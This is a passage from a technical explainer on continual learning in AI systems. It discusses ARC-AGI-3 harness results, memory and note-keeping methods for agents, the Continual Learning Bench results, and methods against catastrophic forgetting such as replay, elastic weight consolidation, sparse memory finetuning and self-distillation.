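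Astra's weights were the same on both harnesses, so the extra 36 points came from what remained in the context. An odd result on the Standard harness also suggests that retained context matters. Astra scored 35.2% there with private reasoning turned off, but only 17.5% with a low amount of it. Perhaps, without private reasoning, it reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness preserved.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a very large rise from its predecessor's 7.8%. The comparison between 7.8% and 99.9% that spread widely in September mixed two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness and the higher one from the Provider Adapter, and admits that TNW's earlier coverage had made the same comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that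 ARC Prize defended its uniform setup as the fair way to compare models. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The Provider Adapter figure seems better for judging what a model can learn within a session, because the model keeps its working from one step to the next.

Later scores are as high. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page doesn't identify the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the 62.7% is probably not comparable with any of these scores. Some other new models still scored very low, including Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%.

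It is less certain how much of this is learning from context. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, so that it knew the genre before it started. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of its benchmark, where Gemini 3 used the standard colour numbering without being told it. To make this kind of preparation harder, the foundation keeps the scored games private and makes them unlike the public ones.

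People can also put their own knowledge into the harness. A harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a more general method, in which software has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, which cover only the public games and use the better result when a game is run twice.

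Despite these doubts, Astra's result is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can work out unfamiliar rules from a small number of trials. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept notes on the position of objects, the effect of each control and unfinished plans, in a compact notation of its own. Working out rules this way is close to learning from few cases, the first requirement for learning a technique.

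However, the games are much easier to learn from than research is. ARC Prize notes that their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and completing a level proves that the player's idea of the goal was good enough. The invented group had no such proof for its scores. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't require players to return to a game a month later.

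### Whether longer contexts could replace weight updates

Some people think that context learning could make much of continual learning in the weights unnecessary. Dou and colleagues call it a compelling alternative to fine-tuning and continual learning because it gives a model specialised knowledge immediately, without expensive training or the risk of catastrophic forgetting. Mowshowitz suggests that Patel could get most of what he wants by putting curated examples of his style into the window. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that better continual learning may well come from building on in-context learning. None of them claims that models will never need weight updates. That stronger claim is still worth considering because, if it were true, an AI system doing research would need only a long enough window.

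One advantage of learning from the context window is that it leaves the weights unchanged, so adding a page about lasers doesn't damage the model's algebra. If the page turns out to be wrong, someone can delete it, which is far easier than removing a belief from billions of weights. A developer can also give two copies of the same model different pages and see which page helps more. Mowshowitz makes a similar point against Patel's saxophone example. He argues that a user can test improved instructions on a model in exactly the same state as often as he likes, which a teacher refining written instructions for one human pupil after another can't do. He is also confident that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could program a robot to play the saxophone, though he concedes that a language model alone would not be enough.

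The most obvious objection is the cost of memory. On the earlier estimate, one researcher's reading for a year would take up 4.5 TB. If a better design saved 93% of that, about 300 GB would remain, which a well-funded project could afford but a company could hardly provide for every user. Even with that saving, the 1.6 billion tokens an agent might write in a year would need about 36 TB. A change to the weights, by contrast, is paid for once and takes up no room in the window. This objection will weaken as hardware and designs improve, though agents will probably also write more.

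A longer window also helps only if the model can use what is in it. The models in CL-bench often overlooked plain statements in texts of moderate length, and a year of research notes would contain many more such statements, some of them out of date. The best models may have largely overcome this by now, but OpenAI still said in July 2026 that a fuller window can slightly reduce performance. Patel expected condensed histories to be brittle outside software engineering, but in ARC-AGI-3, condensing old moves helped GPT-5.6 Sol keep what it had learned. That gives some reason for optimism, although the rules of a game fit into a few lines and it is easy to tell which ones matter. The explanation lost from Patel's programming session was probably a detail that looks unimportant until someone needs it.

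Patel's main objection was that a model loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends. But the provider can save the stored keys and values, or the user can supply the same text again, and the model will behave much as it did before. This is enough for a single page of instructions, just as the newcomer who has to score another fifty parts next month can bring her notes. The text from a year's work won't all fit in the context window, so a person or a program has to decide what to keep and find it again when it becomes relevant.

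## Keeping what was learned in notes and memory stores

Developers have several ways to store a long project's lessons outside the context window and retrieve them later. These methods differ in what the system writes down, when the model rereads it, and what information is lost.

### From notepads to skill files

The simplest method is to let the model keep a page of notes. When Asawa and colleagues tested this for Continual Learning Bench, the model revised a page of structured notes after every step, and the software put the page at the start of the next step. The model always sees the whole page, so it doesn't need to search for a note. But it may lose information at each revision. Suppose an AI system working for the invented group notes that newspaper text gave misleading scores because it also removed the information that a sentence was about two people. After a few revisions, the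 note may say only "don't use newspaper text", which is true but omits the reason, so it wouldn't help anyone moving from names to sums.

Mem0, a memory system, selects the notes automatically. It extracts short statements from each step and stores them. Before the next step, it searches the store and adds the most relevant statements to the context window (ten in the benchmark). Such searches usually turn each text into a list of numbers and pick the stored lists closest to the current one, much as attention compares queries with keys. The store can be very large because the model reads only a little of it at a time, but the model never sees what the search misses. A note about long names shifting the later words has little in common with the question of why part 14 scores 0.02, so the search may well miss it when it is needed.

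Agentic context engineering (ACE) keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task, so the model can use them in all later tasks. But unless an entry includes the evidence behind it, a reader can't tell whether the lesson came from forty experiments or one.

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keep a single long session going by automatically summarising the conversation as it grows, which is called compaction. The summary stays in the context window, so the model doesn't have to look anything up. But the summary is written before it's clear which details will matter, and in Patel's programming session it left out details that were needed later.

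A skill file describes how to do one kind of job and can include instructions, a workflow and tools. An agent normally opens it when a job of that kind comes up. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls skills the de facto way of preparing agents for complex real-world tasks. The invented group's file could include its program and its list of names. Anyone who ran the program with that list would get averages that line up, even without knowing that each name must take up a single token. It is harder to write a file that helps the reader recognise when the method doesn't apply.

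Agents kept written memories well before the current products. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an agent that kept notes while doing tasks such as growing a plant in a virtual world called ScienceWorld. Its earlier notes raised the score on its first attempt by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks. Updating the notes in those settings added another 17 and 7 points, respectively.

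By late 2026, leading products had such methods built in. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes Claude Cowork and Codex as having preset workflows for memory and skills that let the agent choose some of what it keeps and reuses. It is harder to find out whether the notes improve the agents' work.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, who leads the Continual Learning Bench project, and his colleagues built six sequences of cases to test learning. The cases in each sequence share a hidden structure that a system can't know from pretraining but could work out from experience. A series of existing exam questions wouldn't be enough, because solving the first problem of a mathematics competition doesn't make anyone much better at the second, as Asawa explained in a talk in August 2026.

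| Domain | Cases | What a system can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including those that are silent for now | More channels become active in each third |
| Bug fixing | 19 reports | Where a project keeps its code and tests | A second project replaces the first |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival | Each of five studies has its own variables and codes |
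| Database questions | 40 questions | How the tables store their contents | The database changes after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | How the opponent plays | The opponent's style changes four times |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of price | The system sees a different store's data each year |

Two of the researchers checked each sequence first. Two or three experts then judged whether the work was realistic, whether early cases taught something useful for later ones, and whether a learner would measurably improve. Each expert spent an average of 2.14 hours on a round of review.

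In the database task, the system answers questions about product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, so one that took three queries scores 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero. After question 20, the electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, while the old column stays. A system that relies on its earlier notes can then run the same query as before and get the wrong price without an error message. Asawa said in the talk that the models learn of the change but have to work out for themselves which of their beliefs it affects.

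To measure gain, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. In the stateful run it keeps whatever it has accumulated, and in the stateless run the software wipes everything between cases. Since the same system faces the same cases both times, its general ability and the difficulty of the cases largely cancel out in the difference between the two scores. To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

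normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If a system scores 0.2 without its experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement. A system that goes from 0.7 to 0.8 gains half as much but has a higher normalised gain, 0.33, because it had less room to improve.

A system can have a high gain and still do the task badly. In the disease studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain, but only because its score without notes was very poor. Even with notes, it did worse than predicting the study's average survival rate for every group of patients. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report the score itself and the cost.

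The June 2026 paper tested twelve combinations of model and memory, most of them five times. The table groups eight of these combinations by model, which makes the comparison between memory methods fairer.

| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $38.60 |
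| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of the best system and of most of the comparisons, and ACE did poorly at the highest cost. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history at the same cost, and the margins of error were six points or more either way. The conclusion also covers only sequences of 12 to 120 cases, which are short enough to keep in full. Asawa himself wonders whether full histories would work less well over hundreds or thousands of cases, where a researcher would need notes most.

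The averages hide large differences between tasks. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the best system at forecasting furniture sales, where its normalised gain works out at 75%. Most of what there is to learn in that task is a few growth rates. ACE with GPT-5.4 had the highest score at bug fixing but learned almost nothing in radio monitoring. Over the 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard bet) without memory but only about 115 with its notepad. Perhaps it wrongly applied its notes on one opponent to the next.

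Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first case after each change separately from the gain on later cases. The first-case gain indicates stability, because the system has only its older knowledge to go on, and the later gain indicates plasticity. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. ACE and the full history, both with GPT-5.4, showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated cases of the same kind.

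A copy of Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard from 25 November 2026 lists the same twelve systems. The best gain is 24.1%, and most gains differ only slightly from those in the paper. But the gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad has risen from 7.8% to 15.6%, and Mem0, at 22.4%, is now ahead of GPT-5.4 with its full history, at 18.9%. These changes are another reason not to put too much weight on the ranking. The newest models listed are from spring 2026, so the leaderboard can't show how later ones would perform.

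### How systems misuse their experience

In the database task, Asawa and colleagues often saw models keep an early, wrong idea of the tables even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. Asawa guesses that notes make this worse, because a model may be confident in what it has already written and find it harder to edit.

Others overreact to the latest result. One agent forecasting furniture sales scored 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated demand in New York, including demand for king-size bed frames. It changed its forecast for those frames to about 230 a year, with no growth. The next score was 0.936, so it decided that it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16% a year, to 580 frames in 2040. The two scores were almost the same, and the agent could have checked its forecasts against years of earlier sales.

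An agent can also have the right notes and not use them. By the fifteenth dataset in the disease task, one agent had seen studies that measured family history, a protein and cognitive ability. The new dataset lacked these variables, and 28 of the 36 patient groups depended on them. The agent needed to use what it had learned from the earlier studies, but it decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same three survival rates. It scored 0.005, while the achievable maximum averages 0.162.

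In all three cases the system had the information it needed, either in its records or in the feedback, so a larger memory store would not have helped.

### Controlled sequences of tasks

An AI system may fail to improve with experience because its earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues address this in *AgentCL* by building controlled sequences, in which later tasks can reuse particular solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. They compare these with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this overlap. Across coding, online research and reasoning tasks, the ordinary sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs learned from new experience. On the ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes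 made the agent perform worse. An agent that learns well from related tasks may therefore still need protection from irrelevant memories.

SkillLearnBench evaluates skill files on 20 tasks that each require a skill, drawn from 15 fields. It grades the file, the agent's actions and the final result separately, so readers can tell a bad file from a good one that the agent ignored. Every method Zhong and colleagues tested for generating skills did better than having no skills, but none was best on all tasks and models. The methods worked on tasks with a clear, reusable workflow but did poorly on open-ended ones, which is discouraging for research techniques because they include knowing when to depart from the workflow. Stronger models didn't reliably write better skills, so progress in general ability may not solve the problem by itself.

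### Newer models and research tasks

*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on 120 professional tasks, including some in research. Each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer maintains an older processor design, and the list of faults from level 1 comes up again in later levels. The agents kept their memories and skills throughout. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 47.67% of the levels when it could revise its work once after feedback.

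That figure makes the agent look worse than it was. A submission has to meet every one of about 27 criteria, and after a failed level, all later levels count as failed too. Opus 5 passed 66% to 86% of attempts at each level it reached. More importantly, *Continual Learning Exam* has no stateless run, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from learning. With the same six models, the agent programs Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw completed an average of 28.2% and 16.8% of levels, respectively. The software around a model clearly matters, though these programs differ in more than memory.

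Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a more informative test for the invented group in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents short sequences of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data. The agents had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution, without seeing its score on the hidden test data. Each agent did the sequence once with its session and files carried over between problems and once starting fresh on each problem.

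The main measure of research efficiency is the best score found so far, averaged over the whole 30 minutes. If an agent finds a solution worth 0.8 after 6 minutes and nothing better, it gets 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64. If it takes 15 minutes to find the same solution, it gets 0.40. On a 100-point scale, experience improved this measure for all five agents, by 3.0 points for GPT-5.4, 6.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.5 for Opus 5, 20.9 for Sonnet 4.6 and 21.3 for Kimi K3.

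Most of this came from a faster start. With experience, Sonnet 4.6 reached its first working solution in an average of 7.7 minutes, compared with 16.3 without it. A quarter of the way through, the experienced agents were 24 points ahead on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. Sonnet 4.6's chosen solutions were still 7.6 points better. The other four agents ended within a point of their scores without experience, and the two strongest, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse with it.

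Strong models may still need experience. They had less room to improve in these tests, and the problems were small enough to solve from scratch in half an hour. It would be harder to catch up on the invented group's months of misleading scores. The sequences also had only three to five problems, and most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

Qin and colleagues also tested written notes separately from everything else an agent keeps. After each forecasting problem, the agent wrote "insight cards" recording a claim, the evidence for it, its confidence, where the claim applied, what to do and when it would fail. New sessions started with these cards, with cards from unrelated problems, or with none. Sonnet 4.6's final score rose by 14.7 points with the relevant cards and 14.9 with the unrelated ones. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 5.0 and 4.8. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost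 nothing from relevant cards. Perhaps any set of cards reminds a weaker agent of general good practice. These averages cover only four problems, so the test could also have missed a modest benefit from relevance.

Relevant notes helped in some runs and hurt in others. On a solar power problem, an agent running in Codex read in a note that similar data followed a repeating pattern plus a simple correction. It checked this, found that the strongest simple pattern repeated about every 288 measurements instead of every 96, and kept the idea but changed the number. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for a session with unrelated notes.

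On another problem, Sonnet 4.6 read 21 cards that closely matched its data and used the type of model recommended in them. It had a working solution in 9.2 minutes instead of 21.4, but its final error was higher, at 0.588. With unrelated cards, it explored more widely and had a final error of 0.543. With no cards, the error was 0.538.

Opus 5 relied too heavily on a correct lesson. After spending all its time on one large experiment and submitting nothing, it made a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes. On a later problem it followed the rule, trained a small model on part of the data and tried only one other solution. A fresh copy of Opus 5 tried eight and did clearly better, though some of the difference may be because other programs were competing for the same computer. Still, an experienced person would probably have kept the rule and used the remaining 27 minutes.

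### Writing down the invented technique

Most of the invented group's technique could go into a notes file. The formula, the steps and the program are easy to record, and the rule about reference sentences can be included if the note gives the reason for it. The group can also list its failures, and should probably sort them by symptom rather than by cause, because someone who sees a score of 0.02 doesn't yet know that another part has taken over the function.

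An AI system has an advantage here over the physicists who measured sapphire. Checkhov couldn't supply a full record of what his hands did, whereas software can log every command, setting and result with little effort. If the scores stop making sense when "Bartholomew" is added to the list, the logs of old runs will show that the earlier names were short, even though nobody knew that this mattered. Someone still has to diagnose the problem, either by suspecting the names or by comparing the runs systematically.

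It is harder to write down when not to use the method. The note could warn against using it on questions where many parts each contribute a little. That is good advice, but the reader has to recognize, before running any experiments, that politeness is probably such a case. A few worked examples of questions that don't suit the method would help more than the rule alone.

Good notes may be all that a capable reader, human or AI, needs to learn a single technique of this size. Such a reader already knows how to program and how experiments generally go wrong, so the notes only have to supply what is peculiar to this method. The solar power run is a small example of a model using a note this way. But this approach depends on the notes being good. In the card experiment the agents wrote their own, so the results don't show what they could have done with an expert's. A system that has to learn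 a technique by itself has no expert to write for it, so it must notice what mattered, record it with its limits, and correct it later.

Notes may also work less well as techniques accumulate. A researcher with twenty years of experience who sees an odd score may remember a fault from a different project without trying to. An AI system with thousands of notes has to search for the right one, which may share no words with the problem. Knowledge in the weights needs no search, which is the main attraction of training a model on its experience.

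## Why training on new experience erases old ability

Training a model on new experience can damage its older abilities, because many weights affect both old and new tasks, and the new examples contain no information about which weight values the old tasks require. The damage occurs even in a model with only two weights.

### Two tasks and two weights

The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs

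w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A has a single input, (1, 1), and the right answer is 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) solve it. Task B also has a single input, (1, 0), and the right answer is 0. With the same weights the model outputs 0.5, so it needs training.

At each step, the training program multiplies the error by each input and moves the matching weight by half the result, in the direction that reduces the error. On task B, x₂ is 0, so w₂ doesn't move. The other weight, w₁, halves at every step, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and ends up close to 0. The weights (0, 0.5) solve task B, but on task A the model now outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

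The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (0, 1) solve A as well as B. But (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) give the same output on B, so raising w₂ from 0.5 to 1 would not reduce the loss on B.

Researchers call this interference, and something similar seems to happen in language models. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, estimated which weights mattered most when a Llama model with 3 billion weights summarised text or completed code. When they trained a separate copy on each task, the two sets of important weights overlapped little. When they trained one copy on summaries and then on code, the overlap grew, so the code training probably changed weights that the model needed for summaries.

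### Replay

Suppose training alternates between the tasks. The first step on B changes the weights to (0.25, 0.5), and the output on A falls to 0.75. A step on A then raises both weights equally, to (0.375, 0.625), which brings the output on A back to 1. Training on B alone would not have raised w₂. After the next round the weights are about (0.28, 0.72). Each round moves a quarter of w₁ to w₂, so after ten rounds the weights are about (0.03, 0.97) and both answers are nearly right.

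Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. It works well, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that it takes more computation as a model gains experience, because there is more to rehearse. If a system learns 100 techniques one after another, and each time practises every earlier technique as much as the new one, it does 5,050 rounds of practice instead of 100. Rehearsing a small sample of the old material takes much less computation but protects old abilities less reliably.

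Replay also requires the old examples. The hypothetical group could easily keep its few dozen informative failures, but it probably doesn't have access to the text that taught its model programming and algebra. Some methods have a language model write substitutes for the missing examples.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Another remedy keeps a record of which weights the old task depended on, instead of the old examples. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). While the model learns task B, the training program minimises

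L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_B is the loss on task B and wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on A. Fᵢ, which comes from a statistical quantity called Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's outputs on A respond to a change in that weight. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more. The number λ sets the overall stiffness.

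In the two-weight model, both inputs of task A are 1, so F is 1 for both weights. If the loss on B is half the squared error and λ is 1, the best weights are (0.25, 0.5). The model then outputs 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, so it solves neither task. With a larger λ, the model would preserve its performance on A better but learn B less well.

The penalty misses the solution (0, 1) because it treats each weight separately, while task A requires only that the two weights sum to 1. A penalty that included pairs of weights would find it, but a model with 8 billion weights has about 32 quintillion pairs. Treating weights separately may matter less in a real network, because it has far more weights and the old task may depend only weakly on many of them.

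Liu, Wan and colleagues use a newer, related method. They trace how much each weight contributes to the model's chosen word, then give the important weights smaller updates. They report less forgetting than with existing methods.

### Added and sparse weights

A developer can avoid interference altogether by freezing the old weights and adding new ones. In the small model, an extra weight of −0.5 on x₁ gives the right answer on B and leaves A untouched, as long as the system uses it only for B. If it also acts on A, the output there drops to 0.5 again. Someone therefore has to specify the task, or the system has to infer it.

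Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that the model also learns less.

Lin and colleagues wanted a model that could hold a lot of knowledge with little overlap between the pieces. They replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a pool of a million memory slots, each holding trainable weights. As in attention, the model compares each token's query with stored keys, but the token uses only the few slots whose keys match best.

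Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot i by

score = (cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ) × log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

where cᵢ is the number of times the new material uses the slot, N is a number of batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the experiment), and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the uses in the new material. If ordinary text uses one of them in all 1,000 batches, its score is zero. If ordinary text uses the other in only nine, its score is about 0.046. The training program changes only the slots with the highest scores.

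In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. Each training step used many rephrasings of a single fact and changed at most 500 slots. Lin and colleagues measured how well the model still answered NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, and the sparse method again matched the others on the new material while forgetting much less.

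The comparison wasn't completely even, because the sparse method used a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the model with memory slots started out somewhat better. When all methods used the same optimiser, sparse training still caused less forgetting, but by a smaller margin. The tests were also of facts, which may be easier to confine to a few slots than a technique that draws on programming, statistics and judgement.

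Lin and colleagues built the memory pool into their model from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers after pretraining, which would make the method usable with existing models. Sparsely trained models again adapted quickly and forgot little, while fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at school mathematics problems. But the best way to choose slots varied with the task.

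### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from another source. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two on mathematics, chemistry and tool use by training dozens of copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. They rewarded only correct answers and did not penalise the model for moving away from the original.

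They then tested every copy on six general benchmarks, including common-sense questions and programming. The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier ability as they improved at the new task. Those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a substantial amount of it by the time they reached similar accuracy on the new task. The loss was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in earlier ability. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can.

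Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(y) log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

where y runs over the possible outputs. It is zero if training has left the output probabilities unchanged.

One experiment used a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. Researchers trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even digit as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. For example, the network might see a 4 and give "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.2 and "7" 0.2. Reinforcement learning only has to make "7" less likely, which might change the probabilities to 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, a divergence of about 0.4 from the original. Supervised fine-tuning on data that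 labels the picture "8" might change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, a divergence of about 2.7. Both networks would then get the parity right, but supervised fine-tuning would have changed the network far more.

The divergence on the digit task predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). In the language models the fit was weaker but still good, at 0.71. The distance the weights had moved was a poor predictor for the small network, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how distance was measured. Supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the old outputs, which supervised training can also do if its examples suit the model.

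The two-weight model helps explain why how far the weights move is a poor predictor of forgetting. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) changes the weights more than moving to (0, 0.5), yet only the shorter move damages task A. The example also shows a gap in the KL explanation, because both moves produce the same output on task B, so no measurement on B could predict which one causes forgetting. The link between KL and forgetting is a pattern found in experiments, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism or whether it holds in the largest models.

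Lai and colleagues found independently in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to its use of wrong answers as examples of what to avoid. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this explanation by training on only the model's own correct answers. Forgetting stayed low, which supports their view that where the answers come from matters more than whether wrong ones are included.

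### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but often a learner has only a few worked examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on the model's own outputs without a reward. Their method, SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question and an expert's answer, while the student's contains only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's at the same point in that answer.

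The invented group could use its worked cases as demonstrations. With a case in its context window, the model may already respond to a score of 0.02 by overwriting two suspect parts together. SDFT would train it to do so without the case. This is close to the newcomer's test, which is to score fifty more parts a month later.

The method can only teach what the model already does well when shown an example. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a tool-use task with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights. The model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with demonstrations. Its reasoning was also sound in the 50 cases they read closely. The teacher, which is the model shown a demonstration, produced outputs closer to the original model's (a divergence of 0.68) than a model trained directly on the demonstrations did (1.26).

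They then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With SDFT, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, but with supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped rapidly once training on the next began.

SDFT also worked well for adding facts. The model was trained on articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its pretraining data ended. The table gives the percentage of questions it then answered correctly. The indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, didn't name the event but required a fact from the articles.

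| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the context window | 91 | 100 |

The system in the last row was always given the right article, so it did better than it would have with a real search. SDFT did nearly as well without any article to read.

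SDFT's gains depend heavily on the model's size. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Larger models learn more from an example in context, which makes them better teachers. The method could plausibly work even better with frontier models, though the models tested were far smaller.

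SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, and the model still lost some old ability. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which make sense only for the teacher. It was also hard to produce large changes in behaviour with SDFT, such as making a model that answers directly reason at length first. That could matter for research if a new technique requires habits that the model lacks even when shown an example.

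*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to feedback. In its method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), the student writes a program, and the teacher reads the resulting error message and reassesses each token of the program. If the student gave a faulty token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, training makes that token less likely. The error message thus helps to locate the mistake, whereas a bare "wrong" would apply to the whole program.

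They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on programming problems and tested it on those and on other tasks.

| Model | Programming accuracy | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successes | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least, but the differences in forgetting are small. *RL's Razor* would predict small differences, since even the supervised examples came from the same model and were probably close to its usual outputs. The result isn't a fully independent check because Idan Shenfeld worked on both papers.

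### Later challenges

*iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original SDFT favours plasticity too heavily. SDFT trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities, but moving only part of the way towards them might work better. The paper proposes a range of intermediate targets, with the original method at one end. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning on a single task, and derives a trade-off between accuracy on one task and keeping earlier knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues did measure higher single-task accuracy with self-distillation, so either the theory omits something that matters in practice or the advantage is specific to their tasks.

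A more basic objection is that staying close to the old model may be the wrong goal. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* that a model has to change to learn, and that training should connect new material to procedures the model already uses. They add a short description of a familiar procedure to each training problem. For an equation, the procedure might be to rewrite the relation, isolate the variable, solve and check.

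They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on four branches of mathematics in turn. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on the earlier branches ended an average of 42.41 points below its peak. Accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems fell from 63.00% to 7.58%. With the procedures added, the average drop was 7.10 points and accuracy on the school problems was 39.20%.

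The procedures greatly improved a very bad result, but the model's average over the four branches was still 25.12%, slightly lower than the 26.25% it had scored before any of the training. A Llama model of similar size forgot little either way, dropping 4.39 points without the procedures and 4.09 with them. The amount of forgetting can evidently depend as much on the model as on the procedures.

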